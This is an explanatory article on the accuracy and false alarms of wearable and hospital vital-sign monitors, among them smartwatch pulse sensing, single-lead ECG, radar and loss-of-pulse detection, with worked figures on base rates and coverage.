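# How reliable AI vital-sign monitoring is: smartwatches, ECG telemetry and radar, their failures and their false alarms

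## What the devices measure and how an alarm is judged

Vital-sign monitoring is the repeated or continuous measurement of basic body functions, chiefly heart rate, heart rhythm, breathing, blood pressure and blood oxygen level. Hospitals began to monitor heart rhythm electronically in the 1960s so that staff would learn of a dangerous change within seconds. Monitoring has since spread well beyond hospitals. According to *What's the best way to leverage 31 million days of ECG data?* (Johnson, Diederichsen and colleagues, 2025), about half a billion smartwatches contain a pulse sensor. Software processes the sensor signals and triggers the alarms. A growing share of this software consists of classifiers, programs that have learned from labelled recordings to sort signals into categories such as "normal" and "irregular". These systems can raise false alarms and miss real events.

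### Light, voltage and movement

Watches, rings and finger clips use photoplethysmography (PPG), or pulse sensing with light. A small lamp shines into the skin and a sensor records how much light comes back. Blood absorbs some of it, so the returning light dips with every pulse, and the spacing of the dips gives the pulse rate. PPG does not directly measure the heart's electrical activity, so these devices must infer heart rhythm from the timing and shape of the pulses.

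An electrocardiogram (ECG) records that electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Each view of the activity is called a lead. The sharp spike that accompanies each contraction of the main pumping chambers is the QRS complex, which monitors count as a beat. The smaller bump before it, the P wave, comes from the upper chambers. In telemetry, hospitals send the signal continuously to a bedside or central station. The intensive care units that Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) studied for *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* used five electrodes to record seven leads and displayed two of them on the bedside screen. Some watches can also record a short ECG when the wearer touches the case.

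Radar needs no contact with the body. The unit sends out radio waves and measures chest movement from their echoes. Breathing moves the body surface by 1 to 5 millimetres and the heartbeat by roughly 0.3 to 0.6 millimetres, according to figures that Szmola, Hornig and colleagues (2025) cite in *Radar Multiple Bin Selection for Breathing and Heart Rate Monitoring*. The heartbeat's smaller movement is superimposed on that of breathing, so heart rate is much harder to measure than breathing rate.

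### Two rhythms

Most alarms and alerts in this field concern two disorders. One is atrial fibrillation (AF), in which the upper chambers of the heart quiver instead of contracting together. On an ECG, the QRS complexes come at irregular intervals with no P waves before them. AF raises the risk of stroke about fivefold, and up to a third of those who have it notice no symptoms, as Abdelhamid, Reissenberger and colleagues (2025) note in *Fully Automated Photoplethysmography-Based Wearable Atrial Fibrillation Screening in a Hospital Setting*. It often comes and goes, so a brief ECG can easily miss it. European and American guidelines, summarised in the review *Do We Still Need Conventional Holter ECGs*, require an ECG for the diagnosis, so an irregular-pulse notification from a watch is only a reason to record one.

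Ventricular tachycardia (VT) is a fast rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers. If it lasts, the heart may pump too little blood to sustain life, but short runs are common and often harmless. Much of the trouble with hospital alarms comes from monitors sounding for VT that doesn't need treatment. The monitors in the study by Drew and colleagues raised a VT alarm after six consecutive ventricular beats at 100 a minute or more, which takes less than four seconds. Under the guideline the study cites, VT needs treatment only when it both causes symptoms and lasts at least 30 seconds.

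### From signal to alarm

The steps after sensing are much the same for every sensor. A filter removes changes too slow or too fast to come from the heart or lungs. A signal-quality check discards stretches that are too noisy to read. A classifier labels what remains, and a decision rule sets how many suspicious labels trigger an alarm. Someone then has to respond to the alarm.

The Basel hospital trial by Abdelhamid and colleagues had all of these steps. In it, 346 patients with no known AF, on average 72 years old, wore a wristband with a PPG sensor. Software labelled each minute of the signal as normal rhythm, "absolute arrhythmia" (an irregular pulse suggestive of AF) or noise, using the band's motion sensor to help find noise. It accepted a normal minute with up to 18 seconds of disturbance but an irregular one with no more than 3 seconds. The stricter limit for irregular minutes is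 sensible because movement can make a regular pulse look irregular. Two irregular minutes in a row counted as a finding. Technicians then reviewed it, and the hospital offered the patient a seven-day Holter, a portable ECG recorder.

The system flagged twelve patients. Nine accepted the Holter, and it found AF in none of them. Their alerts were not necessarily false, because the ECG recordings began a median of 3.1 days after the first irregular pulse, and AF could have ended by then. The Apple Heart Study, which tested watch notifications in some 419,000 people, had the same difficulty. The review *Wearable Devices for Arrhythmia Detection* reports that ECG patches worn after a notification found AF in 34% of the 450 people who returned usable ones, but that when a notification arrived while the patch was recording, the ECG showed AF 84% of the time. Only the 84% figure measures whether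 an alert was right when it sounded.

Decision rules differ widely in how long they take, and a VT alarm must sound sooner than a smartwatch's AF notification. According to the perspective by Johnson and colleagues, the Apple algorithm in that study checked one minute of pulse every two hours, switched to every 15 minutes after an irregular reading, and notified the wearer when five of six readings were irregular. If the AF is continuous, that takes at least an hour and a quarter. Fitbit's rule requires eleven consecutive irregular readings from overlapping five-minute windows, which takes about half an hour.

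Stricter alert rules reduce false alerts but miss short episodes. Aguilar, Macle and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Wearable smartwatches for atrial fibrillation detection and burden estimation after ablation*. They applied simulated versions of the watch rules to continuous data from monitors implanted in 346 patients before a procedure to treat atrial fibrillation, using recordings from three months to a year after the procedure. With the watch worn from 8 a.m. to 10 p.m., the Apple notification rule detected 71% of the patients whose arrhythmia had returned, and the Fitbit rule detected 64%. The patients missed by the rules typically had the arrhythmia 0.004% of the time. The simulation took the rhythm in each time window from the implant, so these losses come from timing alone and don't include errors in reading the pulse.

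### False, non-actionable, technical, inconclusive

A false alarm is an alarm for an event that did not happen. Drew and colleagues had four nurse scientists check 12,671 arrhythmia alarms against all seven ECG leads and any other available signals, and 88.8% were false.

A non-actionable alarm calls for no clinical response, whether it is false or true but unimportant. Of the 3,861 VT alarms in that study, 502 were true, and 334 of those came from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 of the other 168 lasted 30 seconds or more, and all 12 were life-threatening. The category has limits because four seconds into a run of VT, nobody can know whether the alarm will prove actionable.

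The definition also depends on what counts as a response. Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues (2025) explain in *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* that, under the international standard for medical alarms, an alarm is actionable if staff should intervene within a set time to prevent or counteract deterioration. In their own scheme, going to look at the patient does not count as an intervention. They put the actionable share of intensive-care alarms below 23%.

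Technical alarms concern the equipment, such as a loose electrode or a noisy signal. They made up 31% of the 2.56 million alarms that Drew and colleagues recorded in a month. In *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, they made up 71.5% of the monitor alarms, and detached ECG leads and oxygen probes were the most common causes. Such an alarm can be correct and urgent, because a patient with a detached lead may no longer be monitored.

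Published percentages often combine these categories. *Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine* (Chromik, Klopfenstein and colleagues, 2022) cites a range of 72% to 99% for alarms that are "either technically false" or clinically irrelevant. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* (Fernandes, Miles and Lucena, 2020) gives 80% to 99% for "false and/or clinically insignificant" alarms, but uses the figure as evidence that there are too many false ones. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* (Sowan, Staggers and colleagues, 2021) refers only to false alarms, at 86% to 99.5%. An older count that Fernandes and colleagues describe shows how much the wording matters. Staff in a children's intensive care unit logged 2,176 alarms in a week. They judged 68% false, attributed 26% to their own handling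 of the patient or equipment, and found that 5% led to a change in treatment. The "false alarm rate" for that week is therefore 68% or about 95%, depending on which alarms are counted as false.

Inconclusive results raise a similar problem for watches. When a watch cannot classify a recording, researchers can exclude it or count it as a failure. Suppose that 100 people have AF, and a watch flags 85, clears 5 and cannot read 10. It detected 94% of the readable cases but 85% of all cases. In *Comparative Evaluation of Consumer Wearable Devices for Atrial Fibrillation Detection*, the unreadable share ranged from 7% to 15% across four products. The patients who gave poor recordings on both ECG and PPG devices had a median age of 83, against 68 for the rest. Excluding these older patients removes many of the people most likely to have AF.

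### Accuracy and base rates

Three ratios describe how well a detector performs. Write TP for true positives (real events that it flags), FN for false negatives (real events that it misses), FP for false positives (non-events that it flags) and TN for true negatives (non-events that it leaves alone). Then

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{TN}{TN+FP} \qquad \text{PPV} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

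PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of alarms that are true, which is what the person who hears one wants to know. It depends on how common the condition is. If a fraction *p* of those tested have it,

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity}\times p}{\text{sensitivity}\times p + (1-\text{specificity})\times(1-p)}$$

Take a detector with a sensitivity of 95%, close to the 94.8% that the meta-analysis *Accuracy of Smartwatches in the Detection of Atrial Fibrillation* found for smartwatches, and a specificity of 99%. Test 10,000 people once each:

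| | 0.5% have the condition | 10% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 50 | 1,000 |
| True alarms | 47.5 | 950 |
| People without it | 9,950 | 9,000 |
| False alarms | 99.5 | 90 |
| PPV | 32% | 91% |

The detector is the same in both columns and the number of false alarms is nearly the same, but the number of true alarms differs.

The same pattern appears in real data. Johnson, Zadrozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography*, ran a classifier on 14,606 portable ECG recordings, lasting two weeks on average, and had panels of cardiologists judge a sample of its findings. For VT of at least ten seconds, sensitivity was 98.0% and specificity 98.2%. For AF of at least 30 seconds, they were 99.1% and 96.9%. Although specificity was slightly lower for AF, 82% of the AF findings were true,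 compared with only 27% of the VT findings. By the formula, these figures correspond to AF in roughly 13% of recordings and VT in 0.7%.

### Many tests a day

A monitor repeats its test all day, so specificity per test is hard to interpret without the number of tests. Five-minute windows give 288 tests in 24 hours. If specificity is 99.9% per window and errors are independent, a healthy person has a 25% chance of at least one false alarm in a day (1 − 0.999^288) and an 87% chance in a week. Shorter windows mean more tests and, at the same specificity, more false alarms. *VitalAgent* (Zhu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a system for monitoring ECG and PPG streams, uses ten-second windows, so an error rate of 1% per window would mean between three and four false detections an hour.

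One proposed remedy for false alerts is to alert only after three AF detections in a row. This helps less than it would if errors were independent, because the causes of errors persist. A loose strap stays loose, and an unusual heartbeat looks just as unusual in the next window. Independent errors would rarely trigger an alert: at a 1% error rate, three would coincide once in a million tries, or about once in four months of continuous wear. One patient with weak QRS complexes in most leads produced 45% of the arrhythmia alarms that Drew and colleagues checked. *High Specificity Wearable Device With Photoplethysmography and Six-Lead Electrocardiography* reports that its wrist device gave no false AF results in people with a steady rhythm but seven in people with frequent extra beats.

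Dependence leaves the average number of false alarms unchanged, at 0.29 per person per day in the five-minute example, but concentrates them in fewer people. Fewer than 25% of people will have a false alarm on a given day, and those who do will tend to have several. Johnson and colleagues, for example, use a rate of 12 false positives per 1,000 recording days to forecast that a week of monitoring would give 8% of people a false result. For the same reason, this forecast holds only if each false positive falls on a different person.

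### Alarm load and coverage

Since accuracy per window, per episode and per patient can differ so much, a report has to state which unit it uses. The protocol of the stroke trial *WATCH AFib* lists sensitivity and specificity per patient, per episode and per stretch of analysable time as separate outcomes. The number of alarms per patient-day measures staff workload, which none of those ratios does. Drew and colleagues counted 187 audible alarms per occupied bed per day. At that volume, even a much better PPV would leave a nurse with many interruptions. Exposure to so many non-actionable alarms causes alarm fatigue, in which staff respond slowly or not at all.

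The strength of a zero-false-alarm result also depends on how long patients were monitored. *Contactless and continuous monitoring of respiratory rate in a hospital ward* (Toften, Kjellstadli and colleagues, 2024), a study by the maker of a radar monitor, reports no false or missed alarms. It covered 32 resting patients for a median of 42 minutes each, or about one patient-day in total. Zero false alarms in that time is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to three per patient-day.

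Coverage is the share of monitoring time, or of recordings, for which the device gives a usable answer. In that same study, median coverage was about 90%, but it ranged from 27% to 99% between individual patients with the wall-mounted unit. A device can improve its accuracy by answering only when the signal is easy to read, but this reduces its coverage. Szmola and colleagues compared two ways of extracting heart rate from the same overnight radar recordings of 49 stroke patients. The stricter method had an average error of 0.84 beats a minute and gave a heart rate for 20% of the time, while the more permissive one had an error of 3.99 and covered 82%. Both percentages are of the 244 hours left after the researchers removed the periods of most movement from the original 394 hours. The stricter method therefore gave a heart rate for about an eighth of the full recording time.

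Wrist devices have the same weakness. In the Basel trial only 45.9% of the wearing time was fit for analysis, and in *Validation and implementation of ambulatory obstructive sleep apnea polygraphy screening* 61% of the smartwatch rhythm data was usable. Coverage limits how many brief events a device can detect. A classifier with 95% sensitivity that can analyze 46% of the day will detect about 44% of short episodes if they are spread evenly over the day, and fewer if they tend to occur when the wearer is moving. Hospital monitors can lose coverage altogether. When noise persists, the monitor that Drew and colleagues studied suspends arrhythmia detection, including detection of lethal rhythms, until the signal recovers.

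## Optical pulse sensing on the wrist and how movement corrupts it

### From returning light to beat intervals

Most of the light that returns to a watch's sensor has passed through tissue that absorbs the same amount from one second to the next, so the signal has a large steady part. The pulsing part, which comes from the small arteries widening at each heartbeat, is often only about 1% as large. This small ratio causes most of the trouble with wrist sensing, because any disturbance that changes the returning light by 1% has as large an effect on the signal as a heartbeat.

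Haemoglobin, the red pigment in blood, absorbs green light strongly, so green light gives a clear pulse signal. Infrared light is invisible to the wearer and uses less power. According to Apple (2024), its watches use infrared for background readings through the day and switch to green when the wearer starts a workout, because movement disturbs the green signal less.

Software then has to find the beats. Zhao, Kaisti and colleagues (2025) used a typical sequence of steps in *Motion-Robust Multimodal Fusion of PPG and Accelerometer Signals*. Their wristband sampled the light 32 times a second, and they cut the signal into 30-second windows. A filter removed the steady part by keeping only changes that repeat between 0.5 and 8 times a second (30 to 480 times a minute). For the simpler of their methods, a peak detector then marked each pulse, and the time between successive peaks gave the interval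 between beats.

Heart rate is 60 divided by the average interval in seconds. Rhythm depends on how much the intervals vary. One common measure is RMSSD, the root mean square of successive differences. For intervals $I_1$ to $I_N$,

$$\text{RMSSD}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\left(I_{k+1}-I_k\right)^2}$$

It is high in AF, where each interval differs widely from the one before.

Movement corrupts measurements of rhythm much more easily than measurements of heart rate. If eleven pulses arrive exactly 800 milliseconds apart, or 75 beats a minute, and a jolt makes the detector mark one in the middle 100 milliseconds late, the interval before it becomes 900 milliseconds and the interval after it 700. The average is still 800, so the heart rate is correct. But RMSSD, which measures variation between successive intervals, rises from 0 to 82 milliseconds, making a regular pulse look irregular.

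### What else changes the light

When the arm swings, blood and tissue shift under the sensor and the watch slides a little, which changes the light path. A loose strap makes this worse because the sensor can lift off the skin and let in daylight. An overtightened strap squeezes the vessels and shrinks the pulse. *Criterion Validity of Smartwatches for Measuring Heart Rate and Energy Expenditure* lists skin contact, wrist movement and local blood flow among the things that affect accuracy. Gripping a weight or a handlebar disturbs the signal even if the wrist stays still, because the forearm muscles contract near the sensor. Apple (2026) gives this as a reason for including strength training and cycling in its accuracy tests.

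Cold narrows the vessels in the skin and shrinks the pulsing part of the signal, while heat does the opposite. *Apple Watch 12 heart rate white paper* (2026), a post on the sports-watch review site the5krunner, warns that people who train in the cold may get worse results than Apple reported, since one of Apple's test sites was in Malaysia. During swimming, water gets between the sensor and the skin, cools the arm and drags at the watch with each stroke.

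Tattoo ink absorbs the sensor's light on its way into the skin and on its way out. Neither Apple nor Google has published figures for how much tattoos reduce accuracy. Apple excluded people with tattoos or large moles where the devices sit. Google's *Loss of Pulse Detection* (2025), the user guide to a feature that calls for help when the wearer's pulse stops, says that Google has not tested it on people whose wrist tattoos interfere with the watch.

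The evidence on skin tone is mixed. Melanin, the pigment in the outer skin, absorbs green light more than infrared. It dims the steady and pulsing parts of the light signal in the same proportion, so it should not raise or lower heart-rate readings on average. But a dimmer pulse is closer in strength to the sensor's electrical noise, so readings should scatter more. Zych (2026), on a software company's blog, reports roughly this pattern from an *npj Digital Medicine* review of 82 Apple Watch studies. The average error at rest was only −0.27 beats a minute, but the errors varied more in hard exercise and in groups with darker skin.

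By contrast, Google's Shah and Sunshine (2025) write in *Loss of Pulse Detection on the Google Pixel Watch 3* that they designed the algorithm so that its sensitivity would not differ appreciably by skin tone. Both accounts could be right, because detecting whether a still arm has a pulse is a different task from counting beats during a sprint. But only four of the 156 validation participants in Google's user guide were in the two darkest categories of the ten-step Monk scale. Apple's study could have done more to settle the question, since a fifth of its 1,254 participants had the two darkest of the six Fitzpatrick skin types, but it reported results by activity and not by skin tone.

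### Steps read as heartbeats

Rhythmic movement is especially hard to distinguish from a pulse. A runner who takes 160 steps a minute jolts the watch with each step. A filter that blocked that frequency could also remove the pulse, because a heart can beat 160 times a minute too. Each arm swings forward once every two steps, which adds a second rhythm at 80 a minute, also a plausible heart rate.

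If the runner's heart is beating 130 times a minute and the jolts from 160 steps a minute change the light three times as much as the pulse does, software that reports the strongest rhythm will show 160. Engineers call this error cadence lock. The reading is 30 beats too high, but a signal-quality check that looks for clean, regular peaks will accept it because the jolts are evenly spaced. If the runner's heart rate climbs to 150 on a hill, the display stays at 160 until the steps change. In someone with AF, the same fault could make an irregular pulse look regular.

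Software also needs time to tell two rhythms apart. In a window of *T* seconds, it can normally separate frequencies that differ by at least about 1/*T* cycles per second. For an eight-second window that is 7.5 beats a minute, so any heart rate between about 153 and 167 would merge with the 160 steps a minute. A longer window separates them better but responds more slowly when the heart rate changes.

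### Subtracting the movement

The accelerometer, the motion sensor that counts steps, responds to the jolts and hardly at all to the pulse. An adaptive filter uses it to predict the movement part of the light signal and subtract it:

$$\hat p(t)=s(t)-\sum_{k=0}^{K} w_k\,a(t-k)$$

Here $s(t)$ is the light signal, $a(t-k)$ is the acceleration *k* samples earlier and $\hat p(t)$ is the estimated pulse. The software keeps adjusting the weights $w_k$ so that as little signal as possible remains after the subtraction. The weights can reproduce anything that has the same rhythm as the acceleration. A pulse of 130 beats per minute has a different rhythm from 160 steps per minute, so it remains.

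If the jolts and the heartbeats both come 160 times a minute, the filter removes the pulse along with the jolts. Software can then fall back on the last reliable heart rate and assume that it changes slowly, but heart rate changes quickly during interval training. The filter also fails during gripping, because the muscles alter the light while the accelerometer registers almost no movement to subtract.

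The method also needs a stable relation between movement and light. Each time a loose watch shifts on the wrist, the weights are wrong until the filter adapts again, and some movements never settle into a pattern. *PPG-Sport* states that PPG's reliability "deteriorates sharply" in intense or non-periodic movement, and that earlier datasets lack realistic wrist motion. To address this, it provides a dataset that pairs wrist PPG and motion data with ECG during real sports.

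### How accurate current watches are

Apple sponsored, designed and ran a comparison of heart-rate accuracy in July and August 2026. Participants wore an Apple Watch Series 12 on one wrist and either a Garmin, Google, Huawei or Samsung watch or a WHOOP band on the other. Some also wore an Oura ring. The reference was the Polar H10, a chest strap that records an ECG. People ran outdoors and on a treadmill, cycled, did high-intensity intervals and lifted weights, for 15 to 20 minutes per activity. Separate tests covered rest, desk work, preparing food and walking. Of 1,460 recruits, 1,254 provided usable pairs of measurements.

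Apple scored each device on mean absolute error, root mean square error, and the error in the session's average heart rate. Mean absolute error is the average size of the error. Root mean square error gives extra weight to occasional large errors, such as those from cadence lock. A watch that is off by 1 beat per minute for 16 minutes and by 30 beats per minute for 4 minutes has a mean absolute error of 6.8 but a root mean square error of 13.4.

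The Apple Watch was more accurate in 139 of 159 comparisons at the 99% confidence level. Eighteen were inconclusive, and two favoured the Pixel Watch 4, which was ahead at rest by less than half a beat a minute. The 159 comparisons overstate the number of separate tests, because they are 53 pairings of a rival watch with an activity, each scored three times. Apple also tested its own watch, and did so before launch against models then on sale, so the newer Pixel Watch 5 is missing, as the technology site Android Authority notes.

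Apple published the differences between devices but not the error of each one, so buyers can't tell from the study how far off any of them was. It also didn't report how much of the time each watch gave a reading. Apple required the chest strap to cover at least 70% of each activity but set no minimum for the watches, and it compared only the readings that a watch gave. A watch that withholds doubtful readings would therefore score better than one that shows them. As the5krunner points out, earlier Apple Watches did withhold such readings, and Apple does not say whether the new one does. The participants' average age was 39, and Apple excluded people who took beta-blockers or had unstable heart disease, so the results may not apply to older heart patients.

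Cho (2026), in *Comparative Validity of Smartwatch-Derived Heart Rate and Energy Expenditure*, gives absolute figures for a much smaller group of 62 healthy men, who wore Apple, Galaxy, Fitbit and Garmin watches at the same time, with an ECG as the reference. All four brands came close to the ECG in endurance exercise, but in resistance exercise only the Apple Watch showed no significant difference from it. The limits of agreement, the range that should contain about 95% of the differences, were roughly ±10 beats a minute. Four watches cannot all sit in the usual place on two wrists, so some of them may do better in normal use. Academic tests also tend to lag behind the market. According to the5krunner's *Garmin and Apple* (2026), a paper published in 2026 may cover technology from 2021 or earlier.

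There is less evidence from swimming. Reynolds, Conger and Rider (2026), in *A Pilot Study Examining the Convergent Validity*, compared an optical monitor with a chest monitor in 19 college swimmers. Each swam nine 75-metre stretches of freestyle at three intensities, then two of 100 metres in a preferred stroke. The two monitors' average readings differed significantly. Only three people swam butterfly and four swam breaststroke, too few to show which strokes cause the most disagreement. Chest straps can also slip in water, so part of the disagreement may come from the chest monitor.

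### Reading rhythm while the wearer moves

A heart-rate display can average out a few misplaced beats, but rhythm detection depends on the intervals between individual beats. Zhao and colleagues measured how much movement harms rhythm detection. They recorded 49 elderly inpatients at the heart centre of Turku University Hospital in Finland with a wristband and a portable ECG, and used the ECG as the reference to label each moment as atrial fibrillation, normal rhythm or another arrhythmia. The researchers trained their classifier on 25 patients and tested it on about 460 hours of data from the other 24. They kept every 30-second window, including the poor stretches of signal that many earlier studies had discarded, and sorted the windows into ten equal groups by the amount of movement.

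The team compared a neural network given both PPG and accelerometer data, one given PPG alone, and simple statistical models that each used a single measure of interval variation, such as RMSSD. The main score was macro-AUC, which is the average of the AUCs for the three rhythms. A rhythm's AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random window with that rhythm above a random window without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

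With both PPG and accelerometer data, the network scored above 0.83 in the stillest tenth of windows and about 0.76 in the most active tenth. The PPG-only network declined more, and adding the accelerometer improved macro-AUC by 4.3% overall. The RMSSD model fell below 0.60 in the most active tenth. Movement degrades the performance of a network that uses the whole waveform much less than that of a method that depends on finding every peak.

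The two networks were almost equally accurate. At every level of movement, the one with both sensors labelled more than 81% of windows correctly and the other more than 80%. But 18 of the 24 test patients counted as normal-rhythm patients, so a program that always answered "normal" would be right about 75% of the time if each patient contributed equally and stayed in one rhythm. The AF results rest on the other six patients. The network with both sensors also did better in the stillest windows, so correction for movement probably doesn't fully explain its advantage. Even the most active tenth of an elderly inpatient's day is unlikely to include anything like running. The study's public funders included the European programme ECSEL and the Finnish government agency Business Finland.

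### Why the irregular-pulse notification waits

Irregular-pulse notifications avoid much of the error from movement by checking for atrial fibrillation (AF) when the wearer is still. Each check records a short series of beat intervals. A rule such as Apple's, which requires five of six series to be irregular before the watch notifies the wearer, prevents a single misread series from causing a false alarm.

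The gain in specificity can be large. Let *f* be the chance that the software labels a series from a regular heart as irregular. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least five of six are wrong is

$$6f^5(1-f)+f^6$$

With *f* at 10%, this gives 0.0055%, or about one in 18,000. The same rule barely reduces detection of continuous AF. If the software recognises 90% of irregular series, it will classify at least five of six as irregular 89% of the time. The actual reduction in false alarms is smaller, because frequent extra heartbeats, for example, can make one series after another irregular.

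The watch can miss short episodes. If it checks every two hours, a 30-minute episode has only about a one-in-four chance of coinciding with a check. Even then, the watch cannot send a notification, because that takes five irregular series, and with follow-up checks 15 minutes apart, no more than three fit into half an hour. An episode has to last about an hour to produce five. Restlessness adds further delay because the watch has to wait for the wearer to be still. Aguilar and colleagues' simulation of the rule did not include that delay.

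### Detecting the loss of a pulse

A cardiac arrest leaves no time for an hour of repeated checks. Shah and Sunshine put the fall in the chance of survival at 7–10% for every minute without resuscitation, and at least half of arrests outside hospital happen with nobody there to call for help. Google's Pixel Watch 3 and 4 can make the call themselves. Shah, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Automated loss of pulse detection on a commercial smartwatch*, published in *Nature*, argue that such a feature may improve survival only if it places a minimal burden of false calls on emergency services. The design reflects this, with five stages before a call:

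1. Software looks for a sudden, large drop in the pulsing part of the green signal while the accelerometer shows no movement.
2. A neural network uses both signals to estimate the probability that a pulse has just disappeared.
3. The watch switches on additional lamps and detectors, at other wavelengths and brightness settings, to look for a weak pulse.
4. The watch vibrates and asks whether the wearer is all right. For 15 seconds a tap, a movement or a detected pulse cancels the alert.
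5. A loud sound accompanies a 20-second countdown, which only a tap can cancel. The watch then tries to call emergency services and sends its location.

Every added stage removes some false calls but risks losing some real events. If each of the three detection stages independently let through 88% of real events, together they would let through 68%. Researchers measured a sensitivity of 67.23% in volunteers whose pulse they had stopped at the wrist. The last two stages matter just as much for preventing false calls. In one validation study, the watch prompted wearers 16 times to confirm they were all right, and they cancelled 15 of the alerts. Google says common causes of false alerts are sleeping on the arm and undetected removal of the watch.

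Shah and colleagues report one unintended call per 21.67 user-years. That rate is based on a single call, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one call in 4 user-years to one in about 850. Google's user guide gives one call in 7.75 user-years for one of the studies, which is probably the same call counted over fewer user-years.

Even the central estimate implies that most calls would be false. A million people wearing the watch continuously for a year would generate about 46,000 unintended calls. *Automated cardiac arrest detection using wrist-derived photoplethysmography during withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment* (Edgar, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) puts the incidence of cardiac arrest outside hospital at 50–100 per 100,000 people a year, so those wearers would have 500 to 1,000 arrests. At 67% sensitivity the watch would detect 335 to 670 of them, and roughly 1% of its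 calls would be true. If it made one unintended call per 850 user-years, roughly a fifth to a third of its calls would be true. UniSR's *Loss of Pulse* (2026) describes a seminar in which Sunshine said the false-positive rate since launch has been better than in the pre-launch research, but it gives no figures.

Google does not intend the feature for people with a known high risk of sudden cardiac death, including those with coronary artery disease, and has not tested it on people with reduced blood flow to the wrist.

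It is also uncertain whether the measured sensitivity holds in real arrests. Google's researchers could not wait for enough arrests to happen, so they used an inflatable cuff to stop the pulse in volunteers' arms. To check this method, they compared the signal with recordings made while doctors briefly stopped patients' hearts to test implanted defibrillators, and found no significant difference. Both methods cut off the pulse abruptly, but in some arrests it fades over minutes, and a detection stage that relies on a sudden drop might miss that.

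Edgar and colleagues tested a different wristband algorithm on real arrests, in intensive-care patients whose life support was being withdrawn. Their software raises an alert when the pulsing part of the signal falls by 67% from its level over the previous two hours and there are no recognisable pulses for ten seconds. It detected all 23 arrests in the test group (95% confidence interval 82–100%). It raised one false alert in 172.5 hours of recording, about 1,100 times Google's reported rate of unintended calls, although this system did not check in with the wearer. The patients were dying in bed, so movement can't have caused many errors. The Dutch Heart Foundation and Radboud University Medical Center funded the study, and staff of the wristband's maker co-wrote the paper.

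Evidence from cardiac arrests in daily life is only beginning to appear. In *Out-of-hospital cardiac arrest detection by a wearable* (January 2026), Edgar, Jansen and colleagues reported what they describe as the first such arrest detected by a wristband's sensors. The wearer was cycling. A PPG model detected the loss of pulse within seconds, and a fall-detection model confirmed the collapse. Google's algorithm requires stillness, so it would have had to wait until the rider stopped moving.

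## ECGs from watches and patches: unreadable recordings and rhythms that look like atrial fibrillation

When a watch reports an irregular pulse, the next step is an ECG, which many watches can record. The wearer sits still and touches the case with a finger of the other hand for 30 seconds. The watch measures the voltage between the two arms, using one electrode on the wrist and another touching the finger. Cardiologists call this measurement lead I. *Single-Lead ECG Recordings Including Einthoven and Wilson Leads by a Smartwatch* describes how to record other leads, one at a time, by moving the watch to other parts of the body.

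At 70 beats a minute, a 30-second recording contains about 35 beats. The software finds the QRS complexes, measures how much the intervals between them vary, and reports AF, normal rhythm or no result. A doctor can also check the trace for P waves, which PPG cannot show.

A patch sticks to the chest and records continuously for days or weeks, so it can catch brief episodes of AF. But it also records while the wearer exercises or rolls over in bed, and someone has to read the result, which at 70 beats a minute comes to about 1.4 million beats in two weeks.

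### What one lead leaves out

A standard hospital ECG uses ten electrodes to view the heart from twelve directions. Lead I shows electrical activity running across the chest from one arm to the other, and activity at right angles to that line barely appears. A heart attack may change the ST segment, the stretch of the trace just after the QRS complex, in only some leads, so a normal lead I doesn't rule one out. In a test listed in *Electrocardiogram Devices for Home Use*, a handheld recorder detected a raised ST segment in 64% of 11 patients and a lowered one in 54% of 13. These groups are tiny, but such weak results are a poor basis for reassuring anyone with chest pain.

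Software that looks for irregular intervals can also miss atrial flutter, in which the upper chambers of the heart beat very fast but regularly. The lower chambers often respond to every second or fourth beat, so the pulse can be perfectly regular. In a British study of 483 heart patients, described in Patient Care Online's *Smart Ring Outperforms Apple Watch for Atrial Fibrillation Detection* (2025), physicians who read the single-lead traces recognised flutter and similar rhythms in only 37.5% of cases on the watch and 22.9% on the ring.

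*The Reliability of the Apple Watch's Electrocardiogram*, a study of 469 outpatients, found that the watch's single-lead traces revealed every case of AF, but only 77% of wide QRS complexes and 55% of cases with extra beats from the lower chambers. Extra beats come and go, so in some of the missed cases, none may have occurred during the 30-second recording.

### Noise and filtering

The QRS complex measures only about a thousandth of a volt at the skin, and tense muscles in the arms and chest also produce voltages, which appear on the trace as a fine, fast ripple. This ripple can hide the P waves. Missing P waves are a sign of AF, so a noisy trace of a normal rhythm can look like AF to a human reader. Dry skin or a light touch weakens contact with the electrode, which makes the signal jump or disappear. Breathing and slow movements make the whole trace drift up and down.

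Filters remove some of this noise. Getnet and Dargie (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of the Reliability of Data Collected with Wireless Electrocardiograms*, kept only changes that repeat between 0.5 and 40 times a second, which removes slow drift and the fastest muscle noise. Some muscle noise falls in the same range as the heartbeat and gets through. Filtering can also flatten or distort the smaller waves. The British researchers warned that the "heavily filtered" traces from consumer devices obscure features that doctors need to diagnose flutter and heart block.

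The QRS complexes usually remain the most readable part of a noisy recording because they are tall and sharp. Getnet and Dargie had 54 people attach wireless ECGs themselves and then sit, stand, walk and climb stairs. While they sat, the average interval between beats was 0.77 seconds, compared with 0.79 seconds in hospital ECGs from 2,493 healthy adults. The similar averages are reassuring, but they come from different people, so the comparison can't show whether the device timed each beat correctly.

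Recordings from daily life lose much more. In *Analysis of Autonomic Regulation in Cancer Survivors During Daily Physical Activity* (Farrokhi, Sequeira and colleagues, 2026), 54 people, most of them breast cancer survivors, wore a single-lead chest sensor at home, in gyms and elsewhere. Of 292.6 hours recorded, 83% passed a quality check, and 49% remained after further checks that the beat intervals were plausible. The researchers excluded vigorous activity because its estimates of beat-to-beat variation were so unreliable. The final share is close to the 45.9% from the wristband in the Basel trial, although the two studies had different standards for usable data. Switching from optical sensors to electrodes doesn't solve the problem of movement.

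### Extra beats, slow hearts and pacemakers

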